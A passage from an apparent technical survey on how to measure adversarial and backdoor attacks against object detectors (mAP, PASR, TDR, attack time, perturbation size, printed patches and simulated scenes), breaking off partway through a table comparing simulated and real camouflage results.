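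False boxes can go unnoticed for the same reason. In the first section's example with four pedestrians, the detector returned five boxes, and the least confident one was wrong. The average precision is 0.69 with or without that box. An attack can add hundreds of false boxes while hardly lowering mAP if they all rank below the correct ones.

### Does mAP exaggerate the danger?

Cao and colleagues criticise mAP for the opposite reason, arguing that attacks on pedestrian detection often lower it without putting any pedestrian at risk.

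Cao and colleagues describe two ways in which a patch can lower a detector's measured accuracy without hiding a pedestrian from the car. A patch on his chest can break his box into several smaller, overlapping ones, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5. The tester then records several false positives and one false negative. The detector may also return a single box that covers only part of him. If his full box is 100 by 200 pixels and the detector marks only the top 90 rows, the IoU is 9,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.45, and the tester records a miss. In both cases, they say, the car still receives a "person" box in its path and will slow down or stop. An ordinary attack success rate has the same problem if it uses the same threshold.

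They propose a replacement, the practical attack success rate (PASR):

1. Keep the images in which the detector finds at least one person without a patch.
2. Put the patch on every person in these images.
3. Count a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches his true box, so that the IoU is zero for every prediction.
4. Count an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden.

PASR is the number of successful images divided by the number kept. The table compares it with the usual measures for several patches. All of them were trained on YOLOv2 except the random patch, which has no adversarial pattern. P³A is the new attack from Cao and colleagues, while AdvTshirt and T-SEA are older. The figures are averages over eight datasets not used to train T-SEA or P³A. The usual IoU threshold for mAP and ASR is 0.5.

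| Patch | YOLOv3: mAP (%) | ASR (%) | PASR (%) | Faster R-CNN: mAP (%) | ASR (%) | PASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.61 | 12.09 | 16.99 | 82.50 | 17.04 | 23.07 |
| AdvTshirt | 66.76 | 32.57 | 39.76 | 62.86 | 36.50 | 44.91 |
| T-SEA | 32.22 | 52.28 | 36.16 | 53.39 | 32.41 | 26.03 |
| P³A | 16.45 | 67.40 | 50.24 | 27.00 | 52.55 | 47.46 |

The rows for AdvTshirt and T-SEA are good evidence for the critique. T-SEA leaves YOLOv3 with less than half the mAP that AdvTshirt does, yet it completely hides a person in slightly fewer images. The difference in PASR is larger on Faster R-CNN, at 26.03 per cent for T-SEA and 44.91 per cent for AdvTshirt. A carmaker who ranked the two patches by mAP would worry more about T-SEA, even though AdvTshirt completely hides a person more often.

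For AdvTshirt, however, PASR is higher than ASR on both detectors, even though its rule for each person is much stricter, so the table does not show that ASR is always too high. This can happen because ASR counts people, while PASR counts an image as a success if at least one person in it disappears. The stricter rule lowers PASR and counting by image raises it, and a reader cannot separate the two effects from the final figure.

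Across the eight detectors in this comparison, the random patch scored a PASR of between 16 and 23 per cent, presumably because any rectangle on a small pedestrian covers much of the person. On YOLOv4, the person-hiding patch by Thys and colleagues scored 19.47 per cent and the random patch scored 18.22, so nearly all of that success rate could be achieved without machine learning. A patch's success rate therefore means little without the rate for a plain or random patch of the same size in the same place.

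P³A does best on all three measures in the table, but it was designed with PASR in mind. Its loss function takes the ten most confident "person" predictions and multiplies each one's confidence by its IoU with the largest person in the image. Training lowers the highest of these products. P³A concentrates on one person because PASR requires only one.

### What PASR leaves out

The argument is weakest where it assumes that any box touching a pedestrian will keep him safe. Cao and colleagues did not connect a detector to a car's brakes. If a car estimates distance from the height of a box, a box around only the head and shoulders will make the pedestrian seem farther away. Finding out whether the car stops in time requires testing the whole system.

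PASR can also understate an attack's success in a crowd. If two pedestrians stand close together and the detector finds only one, the predicted box may touch the other pedestrian's true box, and the missed pedestrian then counts as detected. The published formula also does not require the touching box to have the label "person", so a box around a parked car behind the missed pedestrian would have the same effect, as would a box that labels the pedestrian "umbrella".

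False objects do not affect PASR. An extra box on a real pedestrian may be harmless, but a false pedestrian on an empty motorway could make a car brake hard in front of a lorry. The critique of mAP applies only to harmless extra boxes.

Finally, PASR treats every image separately, so it doesn't show whether a detector misses a person in consecutive frames. A detector that misses a pedestrian in every other frame is much less dangerous than one that misses him for two seconds straight. In their test with a printed patch and a slowly moving car, Cao and colleagues therefore measured the longest unbroken run of frames in which the detector missed the person completely. The longest run was 69 frames (2.3 seconds) with P³A and 9 frames (0.3 seconds) with T-SEA.

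ShiftAttack aims to move boxes rather than remove them. According to Winter and colleagues, ShiftAttack counts an attack as successful when an object has no correct box but a misplaced box with the right label still overlaps it. The rule in PASR counts the same result as a failed attack. For a robot arm that has to grasp the object, ShiftAttack's definition is more useful.

Research on backdoors provides separate evidence that mAP can exaggerate an attack's success. In a backdoor attack, somebody tampers with a detector's training so that it works normally until a trigger appears, such as a small blue square on an object. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier backdoor called UBA, which is meant to make the detector miss any object with the trigger. UBA's inventors had measured its success by mAP.

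| Detector with the UBA backdoor | mAP with triggers (%) | Objects that vanished (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 4.89 | 28.65 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44.35 |
| DINO | 0.19 | 97.88 |

FCOS still detected more than 70 per cent of the objects, although the mAP column alone suggests that the backdoor works on all three detectors. Dunnett and colleagues found many duplicate boxes and "phantom" boxes next to the objects, which lowered the mAP. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because UBA's original test put a trigger on every object in an image, while the vanishing test put it on one object at a time. This difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap on FCOS, since the two measures agree so well on DINO.

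### Measures for each kind of failure

A tester can avoid much of this trouble by measuring misses, false boxes and wrong labels separately. For misses, the simplest measure is the false negative rate:

False negative rate = real objects that the detector misses ÷ all real objects

This equals 1 minus recall. The tester has to state whether an object with a wrong label counts as missed. In the invented example, the rate under attack is 55 per cent if wrongly labelled objects are not counted as missed and 70 per cent if they are, since (90 + 20 + 30) ÷ 200 is 0.7. The clean rate is 10 per cent in both cases.

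Two measures of false boxes have confusingly similar names. Winter and colleagues describe the false positive rate in this field as the share of all predictions that are false. False positives per image is the number of false boxes divided by the number of images. Suppose a detector returns 300 correct and 100 false boxes on 100 images. The false positive rate is 25 per cent, and there is one false positive per image. If a vanishing attack then removes 200 of the correct boxes and adds none, the false positive rate doubles to 50 per cent, but there is still one false positive per image. The number per image is therefore the better measure of fabrication.

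Both measures depend on the confidence threshold, so the tester should use the product's threshold. It would also help to count false boxes that touch a real object separately from those that do not. This would answer the objection from Cao and colleagues while still counting errors such as the false pedestrian on the motorway.

Winter and colleagues introduced two measures to separate errors of place from errors of label. The first, AP-loc, is average precision after merging all classes into one. A pedestrian with the label "dog" counts as correct, so AP-loc shows whether the detector still finds objects, whatever it calls them. The classification success ratio (CSR) is

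CSR = real objects with a well-placed box and the right label ÷ all real objects

If several boxes fit an object well enough, only the most confident one counts. The table gives the relative drops for YOLOv3 under four attacks at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The strength parameter is 30 for EBAD and CAA.

| Attack | Main effect | Drop in mAP (%) | Drop in CSR (%) | Drop in AP-loc (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
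| EBAD | Wrong labels | 74.5 | 51.0 | 19.5 |
| CAA | Wrong labels, some false boxes | 92.1 | 67.8 | 52.1 |
| OSFD | Random errors | 91.3 | 70.2 | 93.5 |
| Phantom Sponges | False boxes and delay | 16.0 | 11.4 | 10.1 |

EBAD lowers YOLOv3's mAP by about three quarters, but the detector still finds most objects, as AP-loc falls only from 79.6 to about 64 per cent. CSR falls further, from 85.8 to about 42 per cent, because many of the objects it finds now have the wrong label. An intruder alarm that reacts to any moving object might still work under this attack, but a car that needs to tell a stop sign from an umbrella would not.

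CAA and OSFD reduce mAP by almost the same amount, 92.1 and 91.3 per cent respectively, but AP-loc falls by about half under CAA and almost to zero under OSFD.

In the OSFD row, CSR falls to about 25.6 per cent, so YOLOv3 still finds and correctly labels about a quarter of the objects, but AP-loc is only about 5.2 per cent. Average precision counts precision as zero at every recall level the detector never reaches. If both measures use the same boxes, precision over the levels it does reach can therefore average no more than 5.2 ÷ 25.6, or about 20 per cent, so most of the confident boxes must be false or badly placed.

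However, AP-loc does not always reveal fabrication. Winter and colleagues expect it to be particularly sensitive to false objects, but Phantom Sponges lowers it by only 10.1 per cent, presumably because most of the attack's false boxes rank below the real ones. The number of false positives per image would show the attack much more clearly.

CSR is also flawed because its denominator includes objects that have no box. Localisation failures therefore lower it, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them. If 90 of the 180 detected objects in the invented example lost their boxes and every remaining label was right, CSR would still fall from 90 to 45 per cent. To measure labels alone, a tester can divide the number of correctly labelled objects by the number that still have a well-placed box. In the full example, where 30 labels are wrong, that gives 60 ÷ 90, or 67 per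 cent.

A detector can also return two boxes with different labels for one object. A mislabelling test then counts the attack as successful even though the correct label is still in the output. Dunnett and colleagues therefore add the true detection rate (TDR), the share of attacked objects for which the detector still reports the original class. The table shows why this is necessary. BadDet is an older mislabelling backdoor, and BadDet+ is their own. Both rates use an IoU threshold of 0.5 on COCO.

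| Detector | BadDet: ASR (%) | BadDet: TDR (%) | BadDet+: ASR (%) | BadDet+: TDR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.45 | 75.94 | 99.28 | 2.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.48 | 44.74 | 99.45 | 3.18 |
| DINO | 99.26 | 58.34 | 97.27 | 1.54 |

The two backdoors have about the same success rate. But on FCOS, at least 75 per cent of the objects with the BadDet trigger received both the false label and the true one, because the shares that received each label, 99.45 and 75.94 per cent, add up to 175.39 per cent. On photographs of real traffic signs with a physical trigger, BadDet reached a success rate of 94.06 per cent against Faster R-CNN, but the detector still reported the true class for 99.01 per cent of the signs. A car that receives both "stop sign" and "speed limit" for the same sign may well stop despite the false label.

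The choice of IoU threshold mattered little for BadDet+. Dunnett and colleagues raised it in steps from 0.5 to 0.95, and ASR and TDR stayed stable up to about 0.8.

TDR is as useful for adversarial examples as for backdoors. The mislabelling formula from Chow and colleagues requires only that some well-placed box has the attacker's label, so it would also count a stop sign detected as both "stop sign" and "umbrella" as a complete success. CSR depends on which of the two boxes has the higher confidence score. If "umbrella" scores 0.9 and "stop sign" 0.8, CSR treats the sign as a failure, while TDR counts it as still detected.

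## What an attack costs in time, queries and visible change

Two attacks with the same success rate can differ greatly in how long they take and how visibly they change the image. One may take a fraction of a second per image but leave obvious blotches, while another takes several seconds and makes no change that a guard would notice. Researchers report the time taken, the number of queries, and the distance between the altered image and the original.

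### Attack time and total time

Chow and colleagues define attack time as the time that the attack adds, leaving out the detector's own run on the finished image. Total time also includes detection:

Total time = attack time + detection time on a clean image

A 2020 study compared four untargeted attacks on Faster R-CNN. Without an attack, the detector took 0.14 seconds per image and had an mAP of 67.37 per cent on PASCAL VOC (at an unstated IoU threshold). In the table, SSIM measures the similarity between two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

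| Attack | Total time (s) | Attack time (s) | mAP under attack (%) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEA | 0.17 | 0.03 | 18.07 | 0.652 |
| TOG | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.64 | 0.862 |
| RAP | 4.04 | 3.90 | 4.78 | 0.994 |
| DAG | 7.99 | 7.85 | 3.56 | 0.999 |

UEA is fast because a generative network, trained in advance, produces the altered image without querying the detector. The 0.03 seconds do not include that training. The other three attacks compute gradients on the detector for every image. TOG takes 10 iterations and RAP and DAG take more than 30, but the changes RAP and DAG make are much fainter. DAG is the slowest of the four, but an attacker who has hours to alter one photograph would choose it.

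UEA is fast, but it also does less damage. It produces images of 300 by 300 pixels, which have to be enlarged to 600 by 600 for this Faster R-CNN, and enlarging them weakens the perturbation. When Chow and colleagues ran the detector at the smaller size, UEA cut mAP from 65.33 to 3.86 per cent.

### When attack time matters

Attack time determines whether someone can alter live video between the camera and the detector. Nguyen and colleagues give 10 frames per second as the minimum for monitoring traffic and 2 to 3 for monitoring people walking through an area. At 10 frames per second, the attacker has 0.1 seconds per frame, which is enough for UEA but not for TOG. Against SSD300, a small and fast version of SSD, TOG took about 0.37 seconds, which is fast enough for 2 frames per second but not for 3.

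With 16 graphics cards, the attacker could work on 16 frames at once and keep up with the camera, but each frame would still reach the detector a second and a half late. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker computes it beforehand.

Computing time matters little for a printed patch, because an attacker can spend a week generating it and then wear it on a shirt for a year. A tester who limits computing time can therefore make such a patch look harmless. Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most 10 iterations, and DPatch, a patch attack from 2018, reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 6.37 per cent. Their survey gives the number of iterations in the original DPatch work as 1,000 to 20,000 in one place and up to 200,000 in another. Ten iterations is a sensible limit for an attack on live video, but the 6.37 per cent figure is almost meaningless for a patch that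 will be printed.

Slow attacks also make testing slow. Winter and colleagues timed three recent attacks on an NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics card, with logging and saving switched off. EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. The VOC 2007 test set has 4,952 images, so attacking all of them on one card would take about 23 hours with EBAD, 61 with OSFD and 116 with CAA. Run times this long lead testers to use smaller samples. Nguyen and colleagues used only 500 images for their 49 surrogate-victim pairs, partly to save time.

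The slowest attack is not necessarily the strongest. On YOLOX, which none of the three attacks used as a surrogate, CAA lowered mAP at IoU 0.5 by 10.6 per cent of its clean value, EBAD by 12.1 per cent and OSFD by 84.3 per cent.

### Delay in the detector is damage

A latency attack such as Phantom Sponges is meant to slow the detector down, so the delay it causes belongs with the success rate and the loss of mAP, not with the time the attacker spends on the attack. Reporting both times under one heading will confuse readers, because a good attacker keeps the attack time short and the detector's delay long.

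Suppose a latency attack raises a detector's processing time from 0.03 to 0.06 seconds per frame. Before the attack, the detector could keep up with a camera that records 30 frames per second. Now it can process only about 17 frames per second, so it must either skip the other 13 or fall steadily further behind. Total time, as Chow and colleagues define it, would not include this slowdown because it uses the detection time for a clean image.

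An attacker can shorten the attack time by renting a powerful computer, but the delay depends on the chip inside the product. A tester should measure the delay on that chip, with clean and attacked frames, and count the boxes that reach NMS. Winter and colleagues report how Phantom Sponges affects accuracy but give no figure for the delay.

### Why seconds do not compare

The times for RAP and DAG in the table above hold only for one computer and one version of the code. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 evaluation by Xu, Zhu and Wang in which both attacks took from one to more than ten minutes. Even one minute is 15 times as long as Chow and colleagues measured for RAP and more than seven times as long as they measured for DAG. The number of iterations may explain part of the difference, since Xu, Zhu and Wang's versions used 50 to 100 queries. The rest presumably comes from the hardware,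 the software and the images.

The next table compares the survey's own timings with those from the other two papers. The survey's tests used a GeForce GTX 1080 and a limit of 10 queries. CAA appears as "CAT" in the survey.

| Attack | Nguyen and colleagues (s) | Other measurement (s) |
|---|---|---|
| TOG, random error, on Faster R-CNN | 3.86 | 1.54 (Chow and colleagues, RTX 2080 SUPER) |
| EBAD with two surrogates | 27.27 to 32.32 | 17 (Winter and colleagues, TITAN RTX) |
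| CAA with two surrogates | 28.55 | 84 (Winter and colleagues, TITAN RTX) |

The TITAN RTX is the newer and faster card, and EBAD ran faster on it, but CAA took almost three times as long as on the older card. Hardware cannot explain that slowdown. The most likely cause is the settings, because Winter and colleagues ran each attack with its original defaults. As a result, CAA and EBAD appear to take about the same time in the survey, but CAA appears to take five times as long as EBAD in the benchmark.

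A time in seconds is therefore useful only if the report also gives the graphics card, software, batch size, and number of iterations and gradient computations. With these details, another tester can at least work out whether a faster result comes from a better attack or a better computer.

### Counting queries and gradient computations

Query counts are easier to compare than seconds because they do not depend on the speed of the computer, but researchers count different things. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues count one query each time the attack retrieves the victim's output to update the perturbation. *AttackBench*, a 2025 comparison of attacks on image classifiers by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, counts every forward pass, which runs an image through the network, and every backward pass, which computes a gradient. Ten steps of projected gradient ascent are therefore 10 queries in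 the survey and 20 in *AttackBench*.

Capping the number of iterations does not make a comparison fair either. Some attacks restart several times from random points, and some search for their own best settings, so one counted iteration can involve many passes. EBAD with two surrogates took 32.32 seconds and TOG took 3.86, although each used 10 queries against the same Faster R-CNN on the same card. The survey's query count omits the gradients that EBAD computes on its surrogates.

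Attacks that use almost the same number of passes can differ widely in running time, so it is best to report both. In AttackBench, two closely related attacks called PGD and BIM each used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes on small images. PGD ran for 281.8 seconds, while BIM, from another software library, ran for 692.3 seconds.

Unlike computation on the attacker's own machine, repeated queries to the victim may expose the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues point out this risk and consider the 5,000 to 100,000 queries that several papers allow impractical. The practical limit depends on where the victim is. An attacker who tests printed shirts in front of a guarded yard could hardly manage a dozen queries, but one who buys the same model of camera can run 100,000 at home unnoticed. A report should therefore list queries to the deployed product separately from all other computation.

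More queries do not always cause more damage. Under EBAD with a single surrogate, YOLOv3 lost 25.75 per cent of its mAP after one query and 21.97 per cent after ten. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that later steps shrink the perturbation, but their distortion figures show slightly more change after ten queries than after one. A likelier reason, which they also mention, is that EBAD aims to produce a particular false label rather than to lower mAP.

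### Measuring how much an image has changed

Most papers state visible change as one of three distances between the clean image and the altered one:

- L0 is the number of pixels that changed.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value.

One attacker might make every pixel of a 10 by 10 grey image 2 levels brighter, while another makes a single pixel 20 levels brighter.

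| Distance | Every pixel changes by 2 | One pixel changes by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 100 | 1 |
| L2 | √(100 × 2²) = 20 | √(20²) = 20 |
| L∞ | 2 | 20 |

Changing one pixel by 10 intensity levels and changing 100 pixels by 1 level each are equal in L2 distance. The one-pixel change is far smaller in L0, which counts the changed pixels, but ten times as large in L∞, which measures the largest change to any pixel. An attack usually does best on the distance it was designed to limit, so comparing attacks by that distance favours it.

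L2 also grows with the size of the image. If the first attacker changes a 20-by-20-pixel image in the same way, L2 doubles to 40, although the picture looks no worse. Chow and colleagues divide L2 by the number of pixels and use a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which gives 0.000083 for TOG on YOLOv3. Winter and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 255 without dividing by the number of pixels, and their value for EBAD with ε = 10 is about 4,224. These two values are comparable only after conversion.

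None of the three distances takes account of where in the picture the changes lie or what pattern they form. The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to come closer to what people see by comparing brightness, contrast and structure. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

SSIM = [2μμ′ ÷ (μ² + μ′²)] × [2c ÷ (σ² + σ′²)]

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the clean and the altered image, σ² and σ′² are their variances, and c is their covariance, which is high if both images are bright and dark in the same places. SSIM runs from −1 to 1.

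Suppose an image has an average brightness of 120 and a variance of 100. If an attacker makes every pixel 10 levels brighter, the left-hand factor is 2 × 120 × 130 ÷ (120² + 130²), or 0.997, and the right-hand factor stays at 1. If the attacker instead raises a random half of the pixels by 10 and lowers the rest by 10, the average stays the same but the variance doubles to about 200, and the right-hand factor falls to 2 × 100 ÷ (100 + 200), or 0.67. All three distances are identical in the two cases, but SSIM is much lower for the second change, which adds visible grain, than for the first, a slight brightening that few people would notice.

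LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the original and attacked images by passing both through a neural network trained to classify pictures and measuring the distance between their features inside the network. A higher LPIPS means that the images differ more, despite the word "similarity" in the name, and "patch" does not refer to adversarial patches.

Winter and colleagues prefer LPIPS, citing earlier evidence that it agrees better with human judgement. In their images, changes with an average LPIPS below 0.2 were hardly visible, while those above 0.3 left visible flaws. They present this as an informal observation and ran no study with viewers. LPIPS varies widely from image to image. For CAA with ε = 30, the mean was 0.31 and the standard deviation 0.13, so many images can exceed a threshold even when the average is just below it. Reporting the share of images above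 the threshold would be more informative than reporting the average.

### One symbol, several meanings

Papers usually give the strength of an attack as ε, but its meaning varies between attacks. In EBAD, ε is the largest change to any pixel, as readers would expect. In CAA, it limits the change at each step, so the total can exceed ε. OSFD with ε set to 5 changes pixels by up to 7 levels, and in Phantom Sponges ε limits the L2 norm of the change. The table gives the average changes that Winter and colleagues measured on VOC 2007, on a scale from 0 to 255.

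| Attack | Setting | L∞ | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA | ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD, computed on YOLOv3 | ε = 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges | ε = 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA | ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD | ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

At ε = 10, CAA changes some pixels by more than four times as much as EBAD does, yet the two are about equally faint by SSIM and LPIPS. L∞ also understates how visible OSFD is. OSFD has the lowest L∞ in the table, but its LPIPS is nearly double that of EBAD at ε = 10 (0.19 against 0.11 in the paper's discussion, which rounds OSFD's value differently from its results table). A buyer who accepted only attacks with an L∞ below 8 would include OSFD as the faintest of the six and exclude EBAD at ε = 10, which is harder to see.

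The comparison is a little unfair to OSFD because it resizes the image during the attack. Winter and colleagues measured L∞ before returning the image to its original size and LPIPS afterwards, so some of the LPIPS may come from the resizing. They could measure this effect by resizing a clean image in the same way and calculating its LPIPS.

They also recommend limiting attacks by L2 rather than L∞, reporting that attacks with a lower L2 consistently had a lower LPIPS. The two measures agree well but not perfectly, since Phantom Sponges has a higher L2 than CAA at ε = 30 but a lower LPIPS. Testers should calculate whichever measure they use from the finished images instead of copying the value of ε from the attack's settings.

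### Patches need other units

These measures are poor guides to how visible a patch is. An attacker may give the pixels in a patch any colour, so L∞ can reach 255 however small the patch is. Averages over the whole image can understate the change, because most of the image is unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the average squared change is smaller. In their tests on Faster R-CNN, DPatch scored 36.07 and TOG's faint noise scored 32.13, so the patch changed the image less by this measure, although they describe such patches as easy for people to see.

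The area of the patch is a better measure of visible change, provided that the tester divides it by the area of the object rather than the whole image. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers 8 per cent of a pedestrian's box that measures 100 by 200 pixels. If the pedestrian is farther away and the box measures 30 by 60, the same patch covers 89 per cent of it. At that size, a plain patch with no adversarial pattern might hide the pedestrian from the detector just as well.

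The position and number of patches also matter. An attacker can put a patch on his own jacket, but he needs access to the wall behind him to put one there. Winter and colleagues add shape and realism to these factors, where realism means how well the patch fits its surroundings. They left patches out of their benchmark because no common unit covers both patches and faint noise. No formula measures realism well, so a tester could show people the pictures for a few seconds and ask whether anything looks odd.

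### Success against budget

A result at a single budget can hide large differences, as the EBAD attacks on two versions of YOLOv3 showed. To see such differences, a tester could attack two detectors on the same five pedestrians and record the smallest ε at which each detector misses each pedestrian.

| Detector | Smallest ε for each pedestrian | Success rate at ε = 4 | Success rate at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
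| A | 2, 3, 3, 6, 12 | 60% | 80% |
| B | 7, 7, 8, 8, 15 | 0% | 80% |

At ε = 8 the detectors look equally weak, but detector B withstands every attack at a smaller ε. Plotting the attack success rate against ε would show this difference.

Cinà and colleagues based AttackBench on such curves. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, some of them defended. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and a wrapper around the classifier counted them. For every image they recorded the smallest change that caused an error, then plotted the classifier's remaining accuracy against the size of the change allowed. A strong attack produces a curve that falls quickly, with a small area under it.

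To put all attacks on one scale, they combined the best result for each image from any attack into an ideal attack. The score, which they call optimality, is

Optimality = (ρ × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (ρ × ε₀ − area under the ideal curve)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the ideal attack leaves no image correct. If ρ is 90 per cent, ε₀ is 8 and the ideal area is 180, an attack with an area of 315 scores (90 × 8 − 315) ÷ (90 × 8 − 180), or 0.75. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

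No attack matched the ideal on average, so a tester who runs several attacks and keeps the best result for each image gets closer to the worst case. The implementation mattered as much as the method. On small images, with a limit on the sum of all changes, the original code of the APGD attack scored 90.9 per cent. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library from which HEART takes its attacks, scored 26 per cent because its default of five random starts used up the passes. On larger photographs with a limit on L∞, the original code did worse than the version in another library, scoring 39.1 per cent against 97 per cent, apparently because the two use different loss functions.

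The ranking of attacks does not carry over to detectors, since AttackBench tested none. The method mostly does. A tester can put the same kind of counter around a detector and draw the same curves for vanishing or mislabelling, with one smallest budget per object. He cannot do this directly with mAP, which ranks boxes from all images together and so has no value for a single object. For mAP he has to run the attack at several strengths and plot each result against the change he measured. The results of Winter and colleagues for YOLOv3 allow a rough version, with mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

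| Attack | LPIPS | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.8 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 0.11 | 22.0 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 0.13 | 12.3 |
| OSFD | 0.20 | 6.6 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 0.31 | 6.0 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 0.40 | 19.3 |

An attacker who only wants to lower mAP has little reason to use EBAD at ε = 30, because OSFD and both versions of CAA lower it further with less visible change. EBAD's curve is nearly flat above ε = 10, so a tester who saw only that curve might conclude that the detector's mAP cannot fall below about 19 per cent, when the limit is due to the attack.

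Cinà and colleagues use the far end of the curve, where the change has no limit, to check the attack itself. An attack should always succeed there, and if it doesn't, somebody has applied it wrongly. The same holds for a vanishing attack on a detector, since the attacker can paint over the whole picture.

The cap of 2,000 passes suits an attacker who has to work quickly, but it would have stopped DPatch long before the 20,000 iterations it sometimes used. For patches, a tester should let the attack run until it stops improving and plot success against the share of the object that the patch covers.

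## Tests with printed patches and simulated scenes

A patch that hides a pedestrian from a detector in a digital image may have no effect when someone wears it printed on a shirt. The printer, cloth, daylight and camera all change the pattern before it reaches the detector. A tester can ignore these changes, simulate them, or test printed patches outdoors, where no two trials are quite alike.

### From the file to the camera

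Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, a benchmark of physical attacks, write the detector's input as follows (in slightly simpler notation here):

x + C(P(δ))

Here x is the clean scene, δ is the pattern in the attacker's file, P is the effect of printing on the pattern, and C is the effect of photographing the print. A tester who pastes the file directly into a photograph assumes that printing and photographing change nothing.

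Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) checked an adversarial pattern with a non-printability score before wrapping a real car in it. The score is the sum of the distances from each pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour. For example, a pixel with red, green and blue values of (0, 255, 0) whose nearest printable colour is (0, 195, 80) adds √(60² + 80²) = 100. A low score means that the colours will print accurately, but glare can still hide them, so they printed the pattern on matte film.

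A printed patch loses detail as it gets farther from the camera. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree field of view delivers images 640 pixels wide. A patch 24 centimetres across covers about 266 pixels at half a metre, 89 at 1.5 metres and 13 at 10 metres, which is too few for a fine pattern. The patch also looks narrower from the side. A flat patch keeps 87 per cent of its apparent width when viewed from 30 degrees to the side and half when viewed from 60 degrees.

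In 2019, a cardboard patch from KU Leuven that hid people from YOLO became popular online, and Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras* suggests that it encouraged a wave of shirts with similar aims. Unlike cardboard, a shirt wrinkles whenever its wearer moves. The camera then adjusts exposure, sharpens edges and compresses the picture. Even resizing can matter a great deal, as it did for the AFOG attack on DETR.

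Attackers prepare for these changes by optimising the pattern over random transformations, as ShapeShifter did for its stop signs, and may vary brightness as well as size and angle. The printed pattern can still fail under a condition the attacker did not simulate. Lian and colleagues consider the usual simulations too simple for real scenes.

### What each kind of test controls

| Test | What the tester controls | What the test leaves out |
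|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into photographs | Everything but the patch, because the same photograph serves with and without it | Printing, folds, light falling on the patch, and the camera's effect on it |
| Rendered scene | Weather, sun, distance, angle and surface pattern, all exactly repeatable | Real ink and cloth, the product's own camera, and whatever the simulator does not model |
| Real object in front of a real camera | The object, its position and, indoors, the light | Exact repetition, and every condition that the tester had no time to try |

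Pasted patches are easy to test on thousands of photographs, so they are useful for discarding weak patterns early, but they are poor evidence that a pattern will work outdoors. Rendered scenes are better for comparing two patterns because the tester can view both from exactly the same position in the same light, which is close to impossible outdoors. Di and colleagues photographed the plain car and the wrapped car about a week apart because they had to print and fit the wrap in between, and they could not match the light and camera positions exactly.

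### PADetBench

Lian and colleagues built their scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and applied existing attack patterns to its cars and pedestrians. The benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors. For each attack in the main experiments, they rendered

3 objects × 10 weather conditions × 2 vertical angles × 8 directions × 5 distances × 3 locations = 7,200 images

They also rendered the same views without a pattern and with random noise, so a reader can separate the effect of the attack from the effect of rain or a bad angle.

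The attacks reduced the detectors' average recall by up to 50 per cent for cars, but by less than 20 per cent for pedestrians. Some car patterns, such as ACTIVE, had success rates above 70 per cent, while others stayed below 20 per cent. Most attacks on pedestrian detection also had success rates below 20 per cent.

Lian and colleagues define these success rates as the relative drop in a detection score, in this case recall, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. A fall in recall from 0.8 to 0.4 therefore counts as 50 per cent. They also describe the 0.5 threshold in their recall measure as a confidence threshold, although in standard notation it would be an IoU threshold. Anyone comparing their figures with another study's should check the code first.

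They suggest that the car patterns did better because their designers optimised them in three dimensions, while most pedestrian attacks are flat patches that work from a few angles. AdvTexture, the most effective pedestrian attack, fits this explanation because its makers took extra steps to cover different viewpoints. But cars and people differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not test flat and three-dimensional patterns on the same object.

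The benchmark is better evidence about existing patterns than about the worst an attacker could do. Lian and colleagues took the patterns from earlier papers instead of computing new ones for each of the 48 detectors. Some came from research on fooling depth estimation, which is a different task. Most of the car patterns had little effect on newer detectors such as RTMDet and the recent YOLO versions. Given how misleading failed transfer was for DINO, a maker who uses YOLOv8 should not conclude that a pattern computed on YOLOv8 would fail too.

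### Do simulated results match real ones?

There is little evidence, and the best of it is discouraging. Lian and colleagues' results differ from those in the papers that introduced the attacks. They attribute the difference to newer detectors and more demanding viewing conditions. The simulator may also reproduce the patterns badly, and their main experiments include no photographs of real objects that could rule this out.

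Di and colleagues tested one camouflage pattern in simulation, on a scale model and on a full-size Peugeot 307. The table shows the share of cars that each of three detectors missed, first without the pattern and then with it. RT-DETR is a fast DETR-type detector.

| Detector | Simulation (%) | Scale model (%) | Real car (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78 → 59.50 | 31.56 → 19.84 | 3.87 → 17.00 |
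| YOLOv8 | 29.20 → 63.20 | 39.66 → 47.29 | 4.66 → 10.50 |
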